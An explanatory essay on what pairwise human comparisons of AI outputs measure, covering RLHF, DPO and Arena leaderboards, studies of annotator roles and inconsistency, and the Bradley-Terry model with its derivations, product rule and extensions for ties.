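# What pairwise human comparisons of AI outputs measure, and how preference models represent the items compared

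## Where pairwise comparisons of AI outputs are used

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two things and says which is better, or which they prefer. In artificial intelligence, the two things are usually outputs of an AI system, such as two answers to the same question or two images made from the same caption. The person judging, called an annotator, may be a paid contractor or a volunteer on a public website. Developers use these judgments to train chatbots and image generators, and websites use them to rank the finished systems. In nearly every case, a statistical model turns the choices into a numerical score for each item.

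Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine, and the chatbot gives two answers. In answer A, it says yes under a bold heading and lays out a numbered plan for stopping over two weeks. In answer B, it says in three plain sentences that the answer depends on the medicine, that stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous, and that the patient should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. An annotator reads the question and both answers and picks one. The developer usually keeps only the question, the two answers, and the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, that record doesn't show whether they did so for its layout or because they happened to know something about the medicine.

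The task is much the same for images. An annotator might choose between two images for the caption "an old fisherman mending a net at dawn". One has glowing light and fine detail, but the man is only holding the net. The other is flat and grey but shows him mending it.

People use rating scales differently, which makes scores out of ten hard to compare across raters, even though a score seems to carry more information than a choice between two outputs. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public voting site for chatbots that asks visitors for comparisons because it is difficult to hold so many users to one grading rubric. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for training.

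Marks can also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could say that both answers were bad, which is an absolute judgement. The share who did so averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. This is evidence that comparisons are stable, but not that people choose the better answer.

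### Three uses of the choices

The best-known use is to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer to any prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The reward model learned from these pairs to give higher scores to the answers the contractors would choose. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the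 language model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much during this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that a language model produces during training, so the reward model scores answers that the annotators never saw. If annotators tend to choose answers like A over answers like B, the reward model may well give high scores to confident, well-formatted advice about medicines that don't appear in the data.

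The method had a large effect. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion adjustable parameters, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they also had to guess what the writers wanted.

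*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can also train a language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Each training example is a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The updates are larger when the model still ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. If the annotator chose B for the patient's question, training pushes the model towards writing text like B and away from text like A.

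Rafailov and colleagues' method scores answers implicitly, without a separate scoring network. Apart from a constant that depends on the prompt, an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. They derive the method from the same assumption about human choice that reward models usually rely on, so any flaws in that assumption carry over. The technique is now an ordinary commercial product. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune Gemini models on their own prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

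Public voting sites instead use the choices to rank whole models. Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting. During the period that Chen and colleagues studied, visitors could vote that A was better, B was better, the two were tied, or both were bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast when they already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

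The site then fits a score to each model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one model's answers over the other's. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site adds a model to the leaderboard only once the model's score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. The site may show new and leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes to correct for this.

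Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. By 21 August 2026, the text leaderboard alone used more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* by the Iranian agency Mehr News. In the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points, plus or minus 10, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, plus or minus 5, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site ITHome. These ranges overlap, so the votes don't establish which model is ahead. Arena runs separate rankings for image and video generators.

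These rankings score models, but voters compare two answers to one prompt. A model's score comes from many such votes on many different prompts. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site shares some user feedback with model developers, so a single vote might count towards a leaderboard and later help to train a chatbot.

### From psychology to chatbots

The statistical methods behind these comparisons are much older than AI. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment", which places things on a scale using only people's choices between pairs. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives each item one number. The difference between two items' numbers determines the odds that one is chosen over the other. Most reward models and leaderboards still use this model. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan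 Luce published a general theory of choice that gives the same rule for pairs. Elo ratings in chess are closely related, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose success is hard to define with a formula. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the later move to language, from 2019 work in which people chose among four continuations of a text, to comparisons of summaries, to the general question-answering of InstructGPT and the chatbots that followed. They also point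 out that the optimisation tools came from control engineering, where a designer can often say exactly what success is. Preferences do not obviously define success that exactly.

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone for this. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test, developers can reward the model for being right without using an annotator. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert writes that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The patient's question fits neither case well, because an answer can get facts about the medicine wrong, but no simple program can check whether the advice as a whole was good.

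Developers also use AI judges, language models that compare or score answers in place of people. Much of the data used to train these judges also consists of pairwise comparisons. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairs with a known winner to train a judge that scores each answer separately against a list of criteria, aiming to recover the order that people gave. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a sentence or two in which a person explains the choice, which a comparison alone doesn't record. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and lists of criteria as the two dominant kinds of training feedback in areas where answers can't be checked automatically.

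In a summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, so at least one leading developer still uses human judgments directly. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this data the large laboratories use, and Lambert calls collecting and processing it the most opaque part of modern training. The safest reading is that people now make a smaller share of the judgments, but that their judgments still shape many of the AI systems that make the rest.

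### What a preference is

Engineers call annotators' choices "preferences", but philosophers and economists use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact, so judging Answer A to be longer than Answer B is not a preference. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that A is simply better. It is also comparative, so judging both answers to be bad does not express a preference between them. Annotation tasks often blur these distinctions, since annotators answer both "which is better?" and "which do you prefer?" by choosing between the same two options.

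Theories of preference usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two items, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging the two equally good, which is different from having no judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An annotator could be in a similar position with the patient's question if A is clearer, B is safer, and the annotator doesn't know how much clarity is worth how much safety.

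Most ways of collecting comparisons give annotators little room to say that they have no preference. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data. An early scale for Anthropic's Claude models, which Lambert reproduces, had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one output. A dataset in which every pair has a winner is therefore poor evidence that the annotators had a preference about every pair.

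The other standard assumption is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists often treat it as a condition of being rational, but the encyclopedia describes an easy way to violate it. Someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. The same could happen when people compare AI answers, if accuracy decides one comparison, tone another and layout the third.

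If A's score is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, even if annotators preferred C to A. Giving each item a single score therefore assumes that people's preferences don't form cycles like this. The assumption is stronger when the choices come from thousands of people who want different things. The first question to ask about any such score is whether one number per item describes the choices accurately.

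The other question is what the choices are about. Most philosophers hold that people prefer one proposition, or way things could be, to another, while economists commonly speak of preferences between goods. An annotator who chooses Answer B may like that text better, or they may want the patient to speak to a doctor before stopping the medicine and care about the text only because it makes that more likely.

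## What annotators do when they choose between two answers

An annotator who compares answers A and B to the patient's question has to understand an instruction, read both texts, judge them by some standard, and click on one. The meaning of the click depends on the earlier steps, and careful annotators can differ at each of them.

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's contractors to judge outputs by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. An output was helpful if it followed the user's intention and helped with the task, and truthful if it was accurate and didn't mislead. When these aims conflicted, contractors usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could choose the more helpful output instead only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy or medical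 advice.

The patient's question is medical, so under this rule a contractor should choose B, even if they find A's two-week plan more useful. In borderline cases, however, the contractors were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A contractor who imagines being the patient and likes a clear plan could then pick A. Two contractors could follow the same instructions and choose different answers because only one of them thought the case was borderline.

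Annotators also can't weigh what they don't notice while reading. Answer A looks orderly, and only someone who knows that two weeks is too fast for some medicines can see its fault. An annotator who spots the fault may still be unable to weigh it against B's lack of a plan. If they have to choose anyway and guess, their guess is recorded the same way as a confident choice.

### Taste, judgment or prediction

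An annotator asked "Which is better?" may say which answer they like, judge which one meets some standard, such as medical accuracy, or predict which one someone else would choose. The same annotator might like A's layout, judge B to be safer, and predict that most patients would pick A. Their choice then depends on how they understood the question.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts out such cases by asking why a developer should follow an annotator's choice. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Annotators should choose as the designers would, and designers can overrule choices they dislike.

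Annotators can provide evidence when they know something the designers don't. Their choices may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with those choices have a reason to reconsider.

In the authority role, annotators decide the question, much as a small legislature would. Their choice gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken, because the reason comes from who the annotators are rather than what they know. Coyne doubts that a lone contractor could have this authority. A group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to follow its decisions.

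The wording of the question can point annotators towards one of these roles, although "Which is better?" fits any of them. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are meant to extend the designers' judgment. Those asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" are meant to provide evidence about a fact, and those asked what most people would find offensive are meant to provide evidence about a community. Annotators asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all are meant to make that decision themselves.

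The roles also call for different annotators and different checks. A developer who wants annotators to extend the designers' judgment can reasonably drop those who keep disagreeing with the designers. The same filter would make a survey of public opinion unrepresentative, because it would remove people whose opinions differ from the designers'.

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension because its developers said openly that they were fitting the model to their own preferences. They answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An Anthropic team, also writing in 2022, let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this approach as a search for evidence. Neither team kept strictly to one role. OpenAI also asked applicants how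 well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, and Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack.

When instructions don't specify the annotators' role, Coyne expects some annotators to try to guess the company's view, others to consult their own knowledge, and others to vote for the chatbot they want. He calls this fragmentation. The resulting dataset mixes all three kinds of judgment. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little with one another, but he does not test the idea.

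Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions. Whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact, so annotators should supply evidence, which those with medical knowledge are better able to do. Whether it should sound cheerful or formal is mostly for the designers to decide, since it is their product. The patient's question raises both issues, and a single choice between A and B combines them. With separate questions, someone would still have to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy, as Coyne acknowledges, but they would at least know which votes were about the medicine.

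There is little direct evidence on how much the wording changes annotators' choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this effect with paths through a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One path can collect more points in the stretch that people see while another makes better progress towards the goal, so either could be called the better path.

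The researchers asked three groups of nine people different questions: which path they preferred, which had "better immediate outcomes", and which reflected "better decision-making". The second wording moved choices slightly towards paths with more points, and the third had no statistically significant effect. People who heard only the word "prefer" may already have been judging how well the car was driven, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found such a tendency in their untrained groups. Teaching people to apply one standard, with practice and feedback, had a much clearer effect than rewording the question. Wording could matter more for chatbots, because texts leave more room for interpretation than paths on a grid, but an experiment with a driving game can't show whether it does.

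### When there is no settled preference to report

All of Coyne's roles require annotators to have a view to contribute. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that annotators always have one. The paper's main ideas come from survey research and psychology.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers often correlated only weakly. Many of them seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results substantially.

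A constructed preference, by contrast, draws on things the person really cares about, but the person forms it only while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people respond differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are the same. In experiments from the 1970s, people chose one option over another and then gave a higher number to the one they had turned down. Comparing and rating can therefore put the same two things in opposite orders.

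An annotator who has just read about someone harmed by stopping a medicine too quickly might choose B for the patient. The same annotator might choose A after an hour on the phone with a help line that gave no definite answers. Both choices would be based on real concerns, and both could be made carefully.

Annotators may also choose different answers because they interpret a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Their different choices look like a disagreement about values, so a developer might build a separate model for each group when a clearer question would have been enough. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

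Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. They worry about comparisons involving harm, politics, emotional support and other matters on which annotators may never have formed a view.

### Ratings that contradict each other

To find out how often people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used two public datasets: PRISM, which includes people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings were close enough. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is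 about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single person's scores.

By this measure, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving a harm rating of 100 to one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to one about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

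The percentages are harder to interpret than the anecdotes because the PRISM search matched prompts but not answers. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person may have scored one answer higher because it was better.

The 35.7% figure from PluriHarms comes from just seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. In four of them, the team itself judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. Someone who rated the worse prompt 20 points higher would be right, but would still count toward the 35.7%. After allowing for such differences, the team found that 78 of 673 pairs of ratings (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. This is a better estimate of how often these people contradicted themselves, though it still depends on the team's view of which prompts are equivalent.

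Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to explain the contradictions. They took the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the prompt. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

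The team says this sorting is an interpretation, and other researchers might sort the borderline cases differently. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which the team finds somewhat encouraging. But the coders' method nearly guaranteed that result, because they had asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so their count of 25 non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

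When the team then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so leaving out the others made the verdicts stricter. This is good evidence that it matters whose ratings a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are correct. The team leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Some of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

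A defender of current methods could accept most of this and reply that statisticians can already account for noisy answers by giving each annotator a separate reliability, or by letting some items be noisier than others, so that unreliable answers count for less. On this view, someone who picks B over A three times out of four has a weak preference for B, and a model can represent that.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree about that last case, at least when the person is weighing real considerations. They object that a single noise model would treat different problems alike. In their view, developers should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but rewrite a question that people read in different ways. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms tends towards leniency, whereas in ordinary noise models errors go in both directions.

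The first objection is a good one, because a model can learn that someone picks B half the time but not whether that person is torn or doesn't care. The second has less force for pairwise comparisons, which matters because this study uses only ratings. If a lenient person scores every prompt 13 points lower than a strict person does, the two still agree about which of any two prompts is worse.

### A rising standard and a steady order

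Arena's votes contain both kinds of judgment, since a voter can pick one answer or reject both. Chen and colleagues model the difference using q_A and q_B, the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, and r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if q_A and q_B are both below r, and otherwise picks the better one. If r rises, the voter rejects more pairs but still ranks the two answers in the same order.

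Most of the votes on unchanged models date from 2024. Between January and mid-August of that year, voters became about 14 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of these models. Over the same months, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner. The estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month, and the margin of error allows for a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction.

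Part of the rise came from individual voters becoming stricter. When the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, the chance of a "both are bad" vote grew by 2.3 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter, from their first recorded vote, than earlier newcomers had been. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues accounted for harder prompts and changes to the website. They think people had grown used to better AI. However, the models on Arena improved at an almost steady rate, so the data can't separate that explanation from anything else that grew over the same months. For example, voters may have become better at noticing faults without expecting more than before.

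Their simple model doesn't guarantee a flat trend in the decisive votes, because as voters reject more pairs, the comparisons that remain could be unusually easy or unusually hard. The stronger model's share did fall for some months in 2023, but that data has far fewer votes and covers a small set of early models, so the 2024 result is clearer.

A natural explanation is that a person comparing two texts on one screen doesn't have to remember what a good answer looks like, while a person rating a single text does. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar pattern in expert judgments of beauty. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items singly. The experts also used the rating scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest mark 10% of the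 time and another 81%.

Comparisons avoid one kind of drift, but they do so by not recording whether either answer was acceptable. If A and B both gave the patient dangerous advice, an annotator with only two buttons would still have to choose one, and training would make text like it more likely. Chen and colleagues suggest asking annotators each time for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether the answers are good enough.

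### Asking the same person twice

The flat trend on Arena doesn't show how often one voter would repeat a choice, because a group's overall results can stay steady while its members' choices change. If a thousand people each toss a coin twice, about half of the coins land heads each time, but about half of the people get a different result on the second toss.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people make the same choice twice. People compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own past use of ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The second figure comes from only 29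 comparisons, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers left out slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question with many more people, but about kidney transplants rather than chatbots. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

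On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more divided. The 20% figure is closer to the chatbot result than it looks, because someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer on two separate occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

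Both studies suggest that people waver most when two answers are close, and errors on these pairs can also do the most damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score removed nearly all of what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left most of it intact. An annotator who guesses would reverse only about half of the close pairs, so the harm should be milder in practice than in this experiment.

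Some of the changes Keswani and colleagues observed were more orderly than guessing would produce. They fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and compared the weights it gave the eight facts. Some people came to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Others kept using many facts but weighed them differently from one session to the next. Models predicted the choices of the least stable people less accurately. The error rate of a neural network built on the Bradley-Terry model was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group.

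It isn't obvious which of a person's answers such a network should learn. Someone who starts by weighing eight considerations and ends up weighing two may be tired, which would make the early answers the better guide, or may have worked out what they think, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these cases, even over several sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

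People's reports of their reasons are not very reliable either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose one that correctly mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

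The rejected answer appeared alone, so participants had to remember two unfamiliar texts to notice the swap. Those who forgot which one they had chosen may still have had reasons for choosing it, and some who missed the swap wrote explanations that fitted their original choice. But others gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. Developers who collect written explanations along with choices therefore can't assume that an explanation describes what decided the choice.

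## How the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores

People often choose differently when they see the same two answers again, and the Bradley-Terry model makes use of that inconsistency. It gives each item a positive number, its strength, and predicts how often people will choose one item over another. If answers A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A over B) = a / (a + b).

An answer with strength 3 should beat an answer with strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models and leaderboards usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, and this logarithm is the item's score. With s_A = ln a and s_B = ln b, the same formula becomes

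P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the gap between the scores. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The odds that A is chosen over B are a/b, and their logarithm, the log-odds, is s_A − s_B.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s and collects about two dozen ways to derive it. Many of them rely on one property, the product rule.

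### The product rule

A third answer to the patient's question, C, might say only "ask your doctor". Annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. They choose B over C 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5. Under the model, the odds of A over C are the product of the two, because b cancels in (a/b) × (b/c) = a/c. The product is 3.5, so under the model annotators choose A over C 3.5 times out of 4.5, or 77.8% of the time. Because odds multiply, score gaps add, and the gap between A and C is ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

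Hamilton and colleagues credit a simple argument for the rule to the mathematician Thomas Jech. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. We have to judge between A and C from one comparison of A with B and one of B with C. If A beats B and B beats C, we conclude that A is better than C, which happens 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. If both results go the other way, we conclude that C is better, which happens 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. Otherwise we draw no conclusion. Verdicts for A therefore outnumber verdicts for C by 3.5 to 1.

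Nothing obliges annotators to follow the rule when they do see A and C together. Whether they follow it is an empirical question.

### Luce's derivation

Under Luce's choice axiom, the relative chances of choosing two items stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose annotators pick the best of all three answers and choose A 58.3% of the time, B 25% and C 16.7%. Removing C should leave the ratio of A to B at 58.3 to 25, so annotators should then choose A 70% of the time and B 30%.

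In general, let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C from the full set. When only A and B are available, their probabilities keep the same ratio but must sum to one, so the probability of choosing A is a / (a + b). Multiplying the strengths a, b and c by the same number would not change this probability, so the axiom determines only their ratios.

The axiom has a well-known weakness, the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, driving and taking the red bus must stay equally likely, and since the buses are interchangeable, each option gets a probability of one third. But a bus that differs only in color gives the commuter no reason to drive less. Similarly,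 if annotators who choose A over B 70% of the time saw A, B and a near-copy of A together, the axiom would give the two versions of A a combined 82% of the choices, when they would more plausibly share the original 70%. Pairwise comparisons never show annotators three answers at once, so this fault can go unnoticed in the data.

### Deriving it from noise

The same formula follows from assuming a single annotator whose impressions fluctuate. Each time she reads an answer, her impression of it equals the answer's score plus a random disturbance, and she picks whichever answer makes the better impression. Economists call this a random utility model.

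To get the Bradley-Terry formula, let the disturbances be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that her impression of A falls below some level x is then exp(−a·exp(−x)), and likewise for B. To find how often A wins, take each possible level x of A's impression, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's impression is lower, and add up over all x:

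P(A over B) = ∫ a·exp(−x) · exp(−a·exp(−x)) · exp(−b·exp(−x)) dx.

Substituting u = exp(−x) reduces this to a ∫₀^∞ exp(−(a + b)u) du, which is a / (a + b).

The choice of the Gumbel distribution has a psychological rationale, which Hamilton and colleagues take from a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. When an impression comes from a great many small stimuli, it will often follow a Gumbel distribution if the strongest stimulus decides it, and will be close to normal if the stimuli average out. An annotator who judges A by its single most striking feature would therefore fit Bradley-Terry, while one who averages over everything she noticed would fit Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise. I know of no reason to think annotators reliably judge in either way.

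The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models rarely matters in the middle of the scale. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives A a 77.8% chance of beating C, and Thurstone gives 78.2%. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) finds very little practical difference between the two models.

*Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* reports agreement between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, but their predictions differ widely when one item almost always wins. If annotators choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 600,000. Hardly anyone collects enough votes on one pair to tell which prediction is right.

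### Fitting scores to choices

Nobody observes the true percentages, so the scores have to be estimated from a finite list of choices. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A program starts from arbitrary scores. For each comparison, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result, so an expected win changes the scores very little. Reward models learn by the same principle, except that a neural network computes the scores.

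The best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose annotators compare each pair 100 times and choose A over B 70 times, B over C 60 times and A over C 70 times. Given the first two results, the product rule requires A to beat C about 78 times, so no scores can match all three results. The best-fitting scores predict 67, 57 and 73. These predictions give the correct totals of 140 wins for A, 90 for B and 70 for C, but the prediction for each pair is off by three.

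If the number of comparisons between each pair is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on these totals. Hamilton and colleagues show this by taking one win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, and reversing all three. Every item keeps its total, so the scores stay the same. Annotators who always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would therefore produce equal scores for all three answers, just as if they had tossed coins.

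Some data have no best-fitting set of scores. If an answer wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score has no finite best value. To get finite scores, Hamilton and colleagues require that for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Reward-model data are far from meeting this condition, because many answers appear in only one comparison. Developers rely on the network to apply what it learns from one answer to others, and on limits to training to keep the scores from growing indefinitely.

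### Ties

The basic formula cannot represent a tie, where an annotator finds two answers equally good. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) uses a common remedy, which is to count a tie as half a win for each answer. A pair that every annotator calls a tie then looks the same as a pair that splits annotators evenly.

In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson gave ties a probability of their own. His model adds a third term to the denominator, ν√(ab), where ν is a number that reflects how readily people declare ties:

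P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

The chances of A and B winning are a and b, each divided by the same denominator. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal. With ν = 1 and a 7-to-3 advantage for A, annotators would choose A 48% of the time, choose B 21% of the time and call a tie 31% of the time. A still wins 70% of the decisive choices. In an older model by Rao and Kupper, people declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses the same problem for language models that learn directly from pairs.

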